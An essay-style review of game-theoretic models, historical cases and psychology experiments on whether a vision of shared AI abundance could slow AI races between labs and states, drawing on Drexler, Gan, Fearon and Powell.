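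Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the prize from the other reasons for racing. In Gan's model, three labs are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each lab puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the transition takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the transition takes 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparison is an illustration rather than a forecast.

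In Gan's model, the labs race for two main reasons. Each wants a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the group. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. With a starting catastrophe risk of 25% instead, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. The contest is therefore a large part of the problem, but how large depends on the assumptions.

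The total value at stake does not appear in Gan's condition for how fast a lab goes. With *N* labs, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*f*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *f* is the fraction of the total value that goes to the winner as a prize. In the main case, the figure is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. If everything at stake became a thousand times more valuable and *f* stayed the same, the labs would race just as fast.

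The labs' pace and the risk depend on the fraction of the prize they are competing for. In Gan's main case, that fraction is half, and every lab gets an equal part of the other half whoever wins. If the fraction falls to a quarter, the transition takes about 29 months and the risk drops to 49%. If it rises to three-quarters, the transition takes less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. Abundance would slow these labs if most of the new wealth reached all of them, and would speed them up if most of it went to the winner.

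Persuading one lab to slow down doesn't achieve much. If one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, but the risk falls only to 57%. Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it doesn't limit speed.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about a single firm's restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work.

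Their main results concern the number of firms and the resources those firms have, so they are only indirectly relevant to the size of the prize. With more firms, the race is faster and the risk of catastrophe is higher. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

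Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. If abundance starts to arrive before AGI, early profits from AI could therefore make a race between two or three firms safer and a crowded race more dangerous.

The effect of adding competitors is not settled, however. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model of dangerous competition by one of the same authors, finds instead that additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, all players end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. If real races work like this, persuading everyone except the most reckless developer of an abundance vision would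 change very little.

### Drexler's payoff table

Drexler makes his own argument about incentives in *Coercive Cooperation*, a 2025 essay in his *AI Prospects* series. In it, two great powers each choose between cooperating to achieve defensive stability and trying to dominate. One side's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival tries to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95 | −100 |
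| Try to dominate | 100 | ±100? |

Drexler uses the question mark to show deep uncertainty about who would win. If victory and defeat are equally likely, a mutual struggle is worth 0 on average. The small gap between 95 and 100 reflects his argument that a larger share adds little value.

Drexler claims that informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. But as written, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Trying to dominate yields 100 instead of 95 against a rival that cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 against a rival that also tries to dominate. Abundance has shrunk the gain from defecting against a cooperative rival to 5 points, but even a state certain of its rival's cooperation would still do better by trying to dominate.

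A small risk of failure would fix this. Suppose an attempt to dominate a cooperative rival sometimes ends in ruin, which is worth −100 to each side. If the chance of failure is 2.5%, the attempt is worth 95 on average, the same as cooperating. If the chance is higher, a side that was certain of its rival's cooperation would cooperate too. The real chance is probably above 2.5%, given how little anyone knows about controlling superintelligence in a conflict.

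This leaves an assurance problem, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident enough that the other would. With a 5% chance of failure, trying to dominate a cooperative rival is worth 90. Cooperating still yields −100 if the rival turns out to be hostile. Each side therefore has to be about 95% sure of the other before it cooperates, and few governments have ever been that sure of a military rival.

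On Drexler's figures, more abundance only slightly lowers the confidence each side needs for cooperation to be a reasonable bet. If sharing were worth as much as winning, at 100 points, the required confidence would fall from 95% to 91%. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust has a much larger effect. If good defences cut the loss from −100 to −10, the required confidence would fall from 95% to 67%.

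The figures could also overstate the case for cooperation. In a footnote, Drexler concedes that the 5-point gap rests on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If a leader valued victory at 150, the chance of failure would have to reach 22% to remove the temptation to pursue it.

Drexler thinks the main obstacle is that leaders don't consider mutual security possible. They reject being dominated and dismiss cooperation as unrealistic, which leaves only the struggle. He suggests that a government that sees a better option should press its rival to accept it, preferably by pointing to dangers both already face rather than threatening to punish a refusal.

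### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it alone, it either wins *W* or causes a doom in which everyone loses *D*. A side that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too if the probability of doom exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a standard example of an assurance problem. The post argues that a treaty would then not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part would be verifying what the other side is doing.

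A bigger prize makes agreement harder in this model. If *W* doubles and *D* stays the same, the 10% threshold rises to 18%. But the model assumes that the alternative to building is a standstill worth nothing, whereas Drexler offers a shared future. If both sides could safely reach a future worth 95% as much as victory, a 0.5% chance of doom would be enough to remove the temptation to race. The promise of abundance therefore makes winning more attractive, but it also gives both sides much more to lose by racing if they believe they can share.

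A commenter on the post argued that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living for an extremely long time. The post's author doubts that government officials think about this but says that the heads of AI companies might. A vision that promises an end to disease could therefore make the people it is meant to slow down less willing to wait.

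Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in the interest of any country, including the likely winner. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because a race increases catastrophic risks such as misaligned AI and preventive war, and leaves less time for safety research. They also lower racing alone to 3, because they think a country might need a very large lead to dominate the others, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or attacking its data centres.

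They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. With their revised numbers, a country gets 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back, but against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. They caution against reading much into the exact numbers, and their better argument is that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, while racing may provoke it.

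They also argued in July 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. That claim is harder to defend now, but even if developers were clearly rushing, it would not prove that rushing is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that developers may be moving fast even when it isn't in their own interest. She compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and with no way to learn this from the other cities' hurry.

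If Grace is right, a clearer view of the danger matters more for some developers than a share of the prize. Abundance may not stop a developer who sees no danger in racing, whereas one who believes that racing will probably end in ruin has a reason to stop even without it.

### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people race when they play for money. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more per round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and the company ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing all its earnings,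 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the planned type of analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

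The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less consistent. When both players had just chosen safely, those who were behind made more unsafe choices next, but the effect was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

The players' response to rivals fits an assurance problem better than a simple prisoner's dilemma, since they seemed to care what the other side was doing. But it is weak evidence about AI developers. The players were members of the public in a short game, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could ruin everyone. The prize was 100 units in every race, and the two companies shared it only if they tied, so the experiment can't show whether people take more care when the prize is larger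 or when they expect to share it.

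## How a picture of the future could reach decisions, and what experiments show

A government can respond to the prospect of abundance only if somebody inside it takes the prospect seriously. In 2018 Drexler thought almost nobody in power did, and much of his talk was about how that might change. His plan is to have a policy ready for when officials come to accept the vision.

### Drexler's plan

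In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that the technologies officials find credible do not overlap with those that physics and engineering make realistic. An adviser who asks a defence ministry to plan for a thousandfold growth in resources is unlikely to be taken seriously. Drexler therefore looks for assumptions in between, modest enough to discuss but likely to raise the same policy questions. For example, many ministries will discuss very cheap solar power, while few will discuss collecting energy on the scale of the Sun's output. Cheap solar power would also relax old limits and could pay for removing carbon from the air. Similarly, he would talk about greater defensive stability rather than absolute stability.

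These substitutes are easier to discuss, but they weaken the argument, because a modest expansion deters a grab much less than a thousandfold one does. Officials who consider only cheap solar power and better automation might correctly conclude that the gains are too small to change their policy towards a rival.

The next step happens in what diplomats call "track two" talks, which are unofficial meetings of academics, retired officers and former officials. Participants can draft agreements that their governments would not yet consider. The drafts would then enter contingency planning, where an institution can prepare for an event without saying that it expects the event. Drexler imagines officials replying, "maybe we'll take your advice. We'll see."

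Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would drive an arms race. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. In a 1992 article on the origins of arms control, the political scientist Emanuel Adler gave much of the credit to American strategists and scientists who had worked out the idea in advance and passed it to Soviet counterparts, partly through unofficial meetings. One difficulty for Drexler is that the treaty rested on the idea that defences can be dangerous, while he wants both sides to build a great many of them.

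No one controls the third step. Drexler expects that AI will visibly change so much that the assumptions behind existing policy no longer hold. He expects officials to then look for an alternative and find one that people in many institutions have already studied. Each side will also know that the other has studied it.

Some ideas have gained influence long after they were first proposed. Kashima and Fernando (2019), in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, point out that the free-market programme of the Mont Pèlerin Society, an association of economists and other intellectuals, was far from orthodox in the 1950s and 1960s but may be the orthodoxy now. But that change took decades, and each country could adopt the programme by itself, whereas Drexler's proposal requires at least two rivals to change course at about the same time.

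A sudden advance in AI could also push governments toward racing by making existing military plans for winning look more urgent. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by spending more on missiles, science and space.

Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, is more specific about timing. He thinks it is unrealistic to ask governments to reverse their current policies, so he would let them keep competing for now and prepare a change of course "late in the game, but before a crisis". This preparation involves studying how AI could help build defences and inspection systems quickly, studying how each country's view of its interests might shift, and spreading the idea among analysts who influence rival governments. He thinks the change might take years, or only months if events move fast.

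In this plan, the main pressure on governments comes from not knowing who would win. But Drexler concedes in a footnote that late in the race a competitor might become confident of winning, though he doubts it. He also wants the change of course to happen then. A leader who has just become confident has less reason to share than before, and Drexler notes that its rival might respond with a pre-emptive strike. Waiting may make the plan much harder to carry out, even though it makes the plan easier to propose.

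Planners may not be ready for such speed either. OpenAI warns in a paper on international security that no existing structures, culture or experience prepare states for a century's worth of advances in military science every decade. It gives the example of a class of American nuclear submarines that could be scientifically out of date before the last one is first deployed.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler relies on analysts and advisers to carry the idea to leaders who never asked for it. An analyst applies it, an adviser notices, and a minister eventually asks better questions. Drexler also warns that complicated ideas lose their qualifications when people pass them on casually. The abundance vision seems especially exposed to this. Its full claim is that vast wealth gives rivals a reason for restraint if each can count on a share and can defend it. It is easier to repeat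 only that "AI will bring vast wealth," which works just as well as an argument for racing.

### Pressing a rival towards a deal

One side may accept the idea well before the other. *Coercive Cooperation* considers a country, A, that believes both sides could be secure, while its rival, B, still seeks superiority. B may not know that mutual security is possible, may have armed forces organised around winning, or may fear that A will exploit any concession. Drexler suggests that A put pressure on B to accept an outcome that would also benefit B.

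The risks of the arms race already create much of the pressure, and A can add ordinary diplomatic leverage. Drexler expects some of B's analysts to agree with A, which is a reason to avoid a public confrontation that would make agreement look disloyal. He also wants to redirect the arms race into defensive weapons and inspection technology instead of stopping it. This would create work for arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies, so they would have less reason to oppose the deal than they usually have with arms control.

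Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). "If you invade us, we will fight" is a warning, because any country would. "If you invade our ally, we will use nuclear weapons" is a threat, because carrying it out could be disastrous for the country that made it, so its enemy may not believe it. One side can warn the other that an arms race may destroy them both without having to promise any action.

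In practice, B may find it hard to tell the two apart. The 2026 framework treats a military build-up as leverage for this kind of diplomacy. Drexler also argues that if B understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, the refusal signals hostile intent, and A would naturally arm faster. But A can't observe what B understands. B might refuse because it doubts the inspections would work, or because it suspects that A only wants to slow it down. If A responded by arming faster, B would see a rival that talked about mutual benefit while building weapons, and A would take B's alarm as confirmation that B was hostile.

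A could make the offer more convincing by first opening some of its own forces to the inspections it wants from B. Drexler says that any route to mutual security has to include confidence-building measures, and that B should be welcome to put the same pressure on A. A government's reaction to the idea of welcoming such pressure might be a fair test of its sincerity.

### How shared expectations change behaviour

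Schelling also explained how people can coordinate without an agreement. He asked pairs of people who could not communicate to name the same side of a coin, and 36 of 42 people chose heads. Heads was a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. A widely known abundance vision might work the same way. If a crisis left no time for long negotiations, governments might settle on the one cooperative plan they all knew.

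To serve as a focal point, the vision would have to pick out a particular settlement, and "everyone shares the gains" is too vague to do that. Even "equal shares" is ambiguous, because an equal split between the United States and China gives each half, while an equal split per person gives China about four-fifths. Focal points are also fragile when the players' interests differ. In a 2008 study, the economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked players to pick the same option, such as one of two Chicago skyscrapers, without communicating. Most chose the more famous tower when both options paid everyone equally. When each player would earn very slightly more from a different option than the other player would, they matched far less often.

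In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland studied leaders' decisions in great-power conflicts from the 1790s to the end of the Cold War. He argued that expectations of future trade matter more than current levels of trade. A state that depends on trade and expects it to continue has a reason to keep the peace. If it expects to lose that trade, it may fight while it is still strong enough. Japan in 1941 is a standard example, because the American oil embargo left its leaders expecting their position to get steadily worse.

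Copeland's finding supports Drexler's claim that gains that haven't arrived yet can affect decisions about war. It also suggests that the wrong vision could be worse than none, because a state that expects vast wealth from AI but also expects its rival to shut it out has a stronger reason to act early than a state that has never thought about AI. But Copeland infers expectations from historical documents, which other historians read differently. The states he studied had also traded before and knew what they would lose, whereas no government has experienced a thousandfold expansion.

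Moore's law shows that a shared picture of future technology can organise an entire industry's behaviour. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. No law of physics required this pace, and Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argued in 1998 that such widely accepted promises turn into requirements. Chipmakers invested because they expected competitors to keep to the schedule, and equipment suppliers invested because they expected chipmakers to need new machines. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed what each generation of chips would require and when.

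The belief in Moore's law worked partly because acting on it did not require companies to hold back. A company that acted on it spent more and moved faster, as it would have done anyway out of fear of its competitors. To slow a race, an abundance vision would have to lead companies to hold back, and a company that does so alone loses ground.

### When belief makes the race worse

A side that believes in the shared future may have to compete anyway if its rival doesn't believe in it. Under Drexler's payoffs, a government fully convinced by the vision would still compete if it were only 80% sure that its rival was convinced too.

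A government may take every piece of evidence for abundance as evidence about the next war, because the capacity to build almost anything cheaply would produce weapons as well as wealth. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy holds that AI "will decide the future of military power". Drexler's argument in his 2024 essay depends on leaders understanding both the prospects and their implications in advance, but they could easily understand only the prospects.

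A second possibility is that everyone expects AI to create wealth but doesn't expect it to be shared, in which case a larger prize makes people more hostile to each other. An experiment by the economists Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, published in 2014, gives some idea of how people behave in such a situation. Players could settle a dispute or fight, and fighting had an immediate cost but gave the winner an advantage in later rounds. They fought more often when the game was likely to last longer, because the future was then worth more and winning early let them keep more of it.

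Belief can also attract new competitors. A convincing forecast of enormous wealth is a good reason to found an AI company or start a national programme, and in most of the race models, additional competitors make a race more dangerous. More people then have to hold back, including some who joined because of the vision.

### What happens when people imagine a better society

Psychologists have tested the simpler claim that imagining a better society changes what people are willing to do. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked 201 Americans about their society. Some first described their ideal society. Those who did averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to act for social change, such as by volunteering or donating, and the rest averaged 4.34. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, so a random person from the first group would score higher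 than a random person from the second about 60% of the time.

Imagining a utopia also made people less satisfied with their society, by 0.45 standard deviations, and less inclined to call it fair, by 0.50. It did not make them more interested in escaping into fantasy. In another experiment with 197 people, imagining the ideal society had an effect only if people did it before describing present society. Fernando and colleagues calculated that these two experiments had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. The experiments also measured intentions, which people can express without acting on them.

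These people were each imagining their own utopia, so naturally they liked it. *Greens or space invaders*, a later study by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, tested something much closer to an abundance vision. It had 124 Americans each imagine one of three things: a high-technology city where life was "free of material limitations", a green city with clean energy and "just enough to share", or an ordinary day in their own life. On average, neither city made people keener on social change. But the more people liked the green city, the more motivated they were to change society, and the more likely they were to donate part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the high-technology city had no significant effect on motivation or donations.

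A second experiment with 288 people found that the green city increased intentions to protect the environment. That measure favoured the green city, but the researchers had also thought the high-technology city might make people try harder to improve the economy, and it didn't. Participants thought ordinary people could do more to bring about the green city than the high-technology one. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people expect advanced technology to arrive anyway and see no role for themselves in creating it.

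Neither explanation applies to the head of an AI company, who can do a great deal to bring about the high-technology city. The vision might strongly motivate that person to build AI faster.

The content of a vision also matters, and promises of wealth may win less support than promises of a kinder society. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 people in all. Participants imagined the society of 2050 after a change such as action on climate change, the legalisation of marijuana or a religious group's gain in power. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education, technology, people's character and people's values. Across the issues, support for the change was consistently linked only to predictions that people would be warmer and more moral, not to predictions of more advanced technology or less crime.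 The studies measured associations, so people may also have predicted a kinder society because they already favoured the change.

Kashima and Fernando report that people in many cultures expect future societies to be more competent but less warm. They also describe a study in which people in 27 countries rated their ideal society from 0 to 100 on qualities such as freedom, friendliness and technological advance. National averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico, all below the maximum. If this is right, promising a secure and decent society might win more public support than promising a thousandfold expansion.

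### Fantasies and expectations

A pleasant vision may even reduce effort. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) asked 164 female students to imagine themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, used as a measure of energy, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference was statistically significant but explained only about 2.4% of the variation. In a second study, 50 students imagined either winning or not winning a $200 essay prize, and those who imagined winning felt less energetic. In two more experiments, which compared positive fantasies with neutral ones, energy dropped more when the fantasy concerned a more pressing need.

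The distinction between fantasising about a future and expecting it may be more useful here. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients having hip replacements. People who thought success likely tended to try harder and do better, while those who had the most enjoyable daydreams about it tended to do worse. By this account, a believable forecast that includes a way to get there should affect people differently from a speech about the end of disease.

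Oettingen's theory is that people turn fantasies into action through "mental contrasting", picturing the future they want and then the obstacles in the way. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2026 attempt to reproduce a 2012 result on the technique. Among people with low expectations of success, mental contrasting made no significant difference compared with an unrelated exercise. This weakens the theory, which *Functions of Utopia* used to explain why order mattered, but does not refute the 2011 result about fantasies.

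If a satisfying picture of the future reduced an executive's energy, the race might not slow down. The executive could lose interest first in tedious work, such as safety tests and inspection rules, while competitors and investors kept up the pressure to launch.

### Shared goals between hostile groups

None of these experiments includes a rival. The best-known study of shared goals between enemies is the Robbers Cave experiment, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. They divided 22 boys, aged about 11, into two groups and had the groups compete in a tournament for prizes. The boys were soon raiding each other's cabins and burning flags. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did little to reduce the hostility.

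The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and a truck that was supposed to fetch food wouldn't start, so all the boys pulled it with a rope. Hostility fell over several days of such tasks. The share of friends that boys chose from the rival group rose from 6% to 36% in one group and from 8% to 23% in the other.

Later critics have damaged the study's standing. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) draws on Sherif's archives and describes how camp staff encouraged the conflict. By her account, the boys at an earlier camp in 1953 had made friends before the researchers divided them. They refused to fight and suspected the staff of manipulating them, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. In the 1970s, the social psychologist Michael Billig had argued that the adults were a third group in the study, because they controlled both groups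 of boys. No outside authority has such control over the United States and China.

Even at face value, Robbers Cave offers limited support for an abundance vision. The boys' water supply had already failed, they could all see it, and neither group could gain by fixing it first. A leading AI developer may well think it can reach abundance without its rival. Avoiding an AI catastrophe is more like fixing the water supply, at least if both sides agree that the danger is real. A joint effort also has to succeed to improve relations. Stephen Worchel and colleagues found in 1977 that groups that had previously competed liked each other less after failing at a shared task.

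### Offers that provoke anger

Drexler concedes in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* that his payoffs may leave out the value of "reclaiming sacred national soil". In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki tested how 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students responded to material offers over such things. Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal that gave up something many on their side held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some saw only this deal, some saw it with money or other material benefits added, and some saw it with a painful symbolic concession from the enemy.

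The material benefits made people who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence, while the enemy's symbolic concession made them less so. People who did not hold it sacred responded to the benefits much as an economist would expect. The same offer could therefore win over a country's moderates while angering the people most willing to fight.

People can come to hold a technology sacred too. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found in 2010 that a small but politically significant minority of Iranians saw their country's nuclear programme this way, and that offering them economic incentives to give it up made them angrier and more opposed to a deal. If a government or its voters came to see leadership in AI as a matter of national honour, they might take an offer of shared abundance as an attempt to buy them off.

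Recognition as an equal might then be more persuasive than a large share of the gains, and it costs much less. An American proposal that gave China half of a vast fortune but left Washington in charge of the inspections could fail for this reason. The result also fits Bain and colleagues' finding that people care whether a future society is kind and moral.

### From volunteers to heads of state

Most of the people in these studies were students, online volunteers or children, but political elites usually respond in much the same way as the public, according to political scientist Joshua Kertzer's 2022 comparison of 48 experiments run on both groups. There is also a little direct evidence from leaders on sacred values. When Atran and colleagues put similar trades to Middle Eastern leaders, Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior Hamas official, angrily refused to give up the right of return in exchange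 for American aid, but said that an Israeli apology would be a beginning.

The sacred-values results therefore probably apply best to an AI race, because they come from people in a real conflict and the leaders' answers followed the same pattern. Robbers Cave applies poorly, because the researchers controlled the boys' whole environment. The studies of utopias and fantasies measure whether a vision makes people do more, such as donate, study or volunteer, but easing a race requires people to do less than they could while a rival watches. Recruiting ministers as participants would not fix this mismatch. Someone inspired to work for a better future may see winning the race as the way to get it.

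Leaders also rarely decide alone. A president who found the vision convincing would still have to persuade generals, legislators and allies, and a chief executive would have to persuade investors. This could protect a country from one person's enthusiasm, but it also means that convincing the leader alone may have little effect. Copeland's cases include all of these pressures, which makes them more realistic than any experiment, but we can't observe what the same leaders would have done with different expectations.

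The editorial *No time like the future* argues that social psychology has not yet made its own contribution to understanding how people deal with possible futures. A direct test of Drexler's claim would not be hard to design. Researchers could reuse the race game from Fernández Domingos and Han, vary the size of the prize and the loser's share, and tell some pairs that both players had seen the same plan for dividing the prize. Retired officials and company executives could play it as easily as online volunteers.

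## Why parties that want the same future can still fail to agree on the interim

Suppose both governments in an AI race accept the abundance vision, and each knows the other does. They still have to settle who controls the most advanced AI until abundance arrives. That means deciding how many chips each side may keep, whose inspectors may visit whose data centres, who may train the next model, and what happens to a side that cheats. Many answers would leave both sides better off than racing, but the governments will disagree about which is best.

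### Choosing between good deals

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied this kind of disagreement in a 1991 article on international communications, subtitled "Life on the Pareto Frontier". The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Everyone can gain by reaching the frontier, but choosing a point on it is zero-sum, and Krasner found that power decided the choice. Radio signals on the same frequency interfere, so countries had to create common rules for using the spectrum, and those rules changed as the balance of power changed. Photographing other countries from satellites doesn't require their help, so the states that could do it had little need to compromise, and no common rules emerged.

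The party leading in AI has a reason to bargain if it needs its rival's restraint to reach abundance safely. If it thinks it can get there alone, the rival has little to offer except a promise not to interfere. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that bargaining can produce an efficient result that isn't fair. If the powerful use a head start to lock in their advantage, exponential growth for everyone doesn't help the others much.

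Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, splits cooperation into two stages, in which states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. In his model, each state prefers a different one of two possible agreements. Both hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that cheats gains briefly but loses the benefits of cooperation for good.

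The more the states care about the future, the easier the agreement is to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose. But the better deal is then also worth more, since the state that gets it will enjoy it for a long time, and a year's delay matters less by comparison. So both states hold out longer. Suppose the two deals give a state *x* or *y* of a benefit worth 1 a year, its discount rate is *r*, and having no deal costs the two states *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> a year. A standoff that doesn't end at once then lasts, on average,

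(*x* − *y*) ÷ *r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)] years.

Halving the discount rate doubles the wait for an agreement. This complicates Drexler's argument, which depends on leaders who look far enough ahead to consider the whole expansion, because those leaders have the most reason to hold out for better terms.

The size of the prize has the opposite effect, at least if neither side can get it without a deal. The table puts Drexler's assumptions into Fearon's model, though neither made this calculation. Each side starts with 0.5 and has logarithmic utility. There are two possible deals, and each gives a different side the larger share.

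| Total and possible splits | Average standoff, 5% discount rate | Average standoff, 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, split 60/40 or 40/60 | 22 years | 111 years |
| 1,000, split 60/40 or 40/60 | 7 months | 3 years |
| 1,000, split 90/10 or 10/90 | 4 years | 21 years |
| 1,000, split 60/40 or 40/60, each side already has 300 without a deal | 14 years | 70 years |

If the total rises from 1.5 to 1,000, the better deal is worth no more than before, but the sides lose far more each year they go without a deal, so one of them gives in sooner. That advantage mostly disappears if the wealth arrives before the agreement. Two sides that already have 300 units each can comfortably argue for years. AI is producing wealth now without a treaty, so real negotiators may feel much less urgency than the vision implies.

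These are the slowest outcomes in a model that allows only two deals. Fearon notes that when states can propose any split and know each other's bottom lines, theory usually predicts immediate agreement. Long standoffs can return when the bottom lines are secret, because states hold out to prove that they can manage without a deal.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this provided for little in return. In Fearon's reading, Dulles and President Eisenhower knew that the arms race was costly but expected to outlast the Soviets and get better terms. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to delay an agreement.

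Fearon's model also predicts that states won't bargain seriously if they expect any agreement to be unenforceable, though they may still sign vague agreements for political reasons. A joint statement about shared abundance could therefore mean that neither government expects to be held to it.

### Promises the winner could break

Bargaining over terms can delay an agreement, but the parties may also reject terms they both like because they don't believe each other's promises. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that because fighting destroys resources, some division of what exists before a war must be better for both sides than fighting. He shows that this holds even if the thing in dispute can't be divided, since the two sides could draw lots for it. But they may have no way to make the winner of the draw stop there, or the loser accept the result.

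This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because whoever makes it will later be able to gain by breaking it. Powell builds on a 1995 article by Fearon that identified three versions. A declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger. Either side may attack because striking first brings an advantage. And states may fight over a source of power, such as high ground, because whoever gives it up will face further demands from a stronger opponent. Powell traces all three to large, rapid shifts in power. A deal on AI could involve all three, since chips and the right to train models are also sources of power.

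He gives a condition for the first. Suppose a war destroys a fraction *d* of everything the two states would have divided, and the winner takes the rest for good. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, a sufficiently patient declining state will attack now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the total, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

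This condition does not depend on total wealth, so a thousandfold increase matters only if war would then destroy a larger fraction of it, which it might. If a major war prevented all of that growth and left both states at today's level, they would lose 99.9% of what they could have had, and a preventive war would make no sense. Drexler's argument is strong in that case. But if a cyberattack could settle the contest while destroying only 1% of the eventual wealth, an expected shift of little more than one percentage point would justify the attack.

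Laggards may have other forms of attack that they see as limited. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler mentions a nuclear explosion high above the sea off a rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck unprotected data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly harming anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the rival would respond only in kind.

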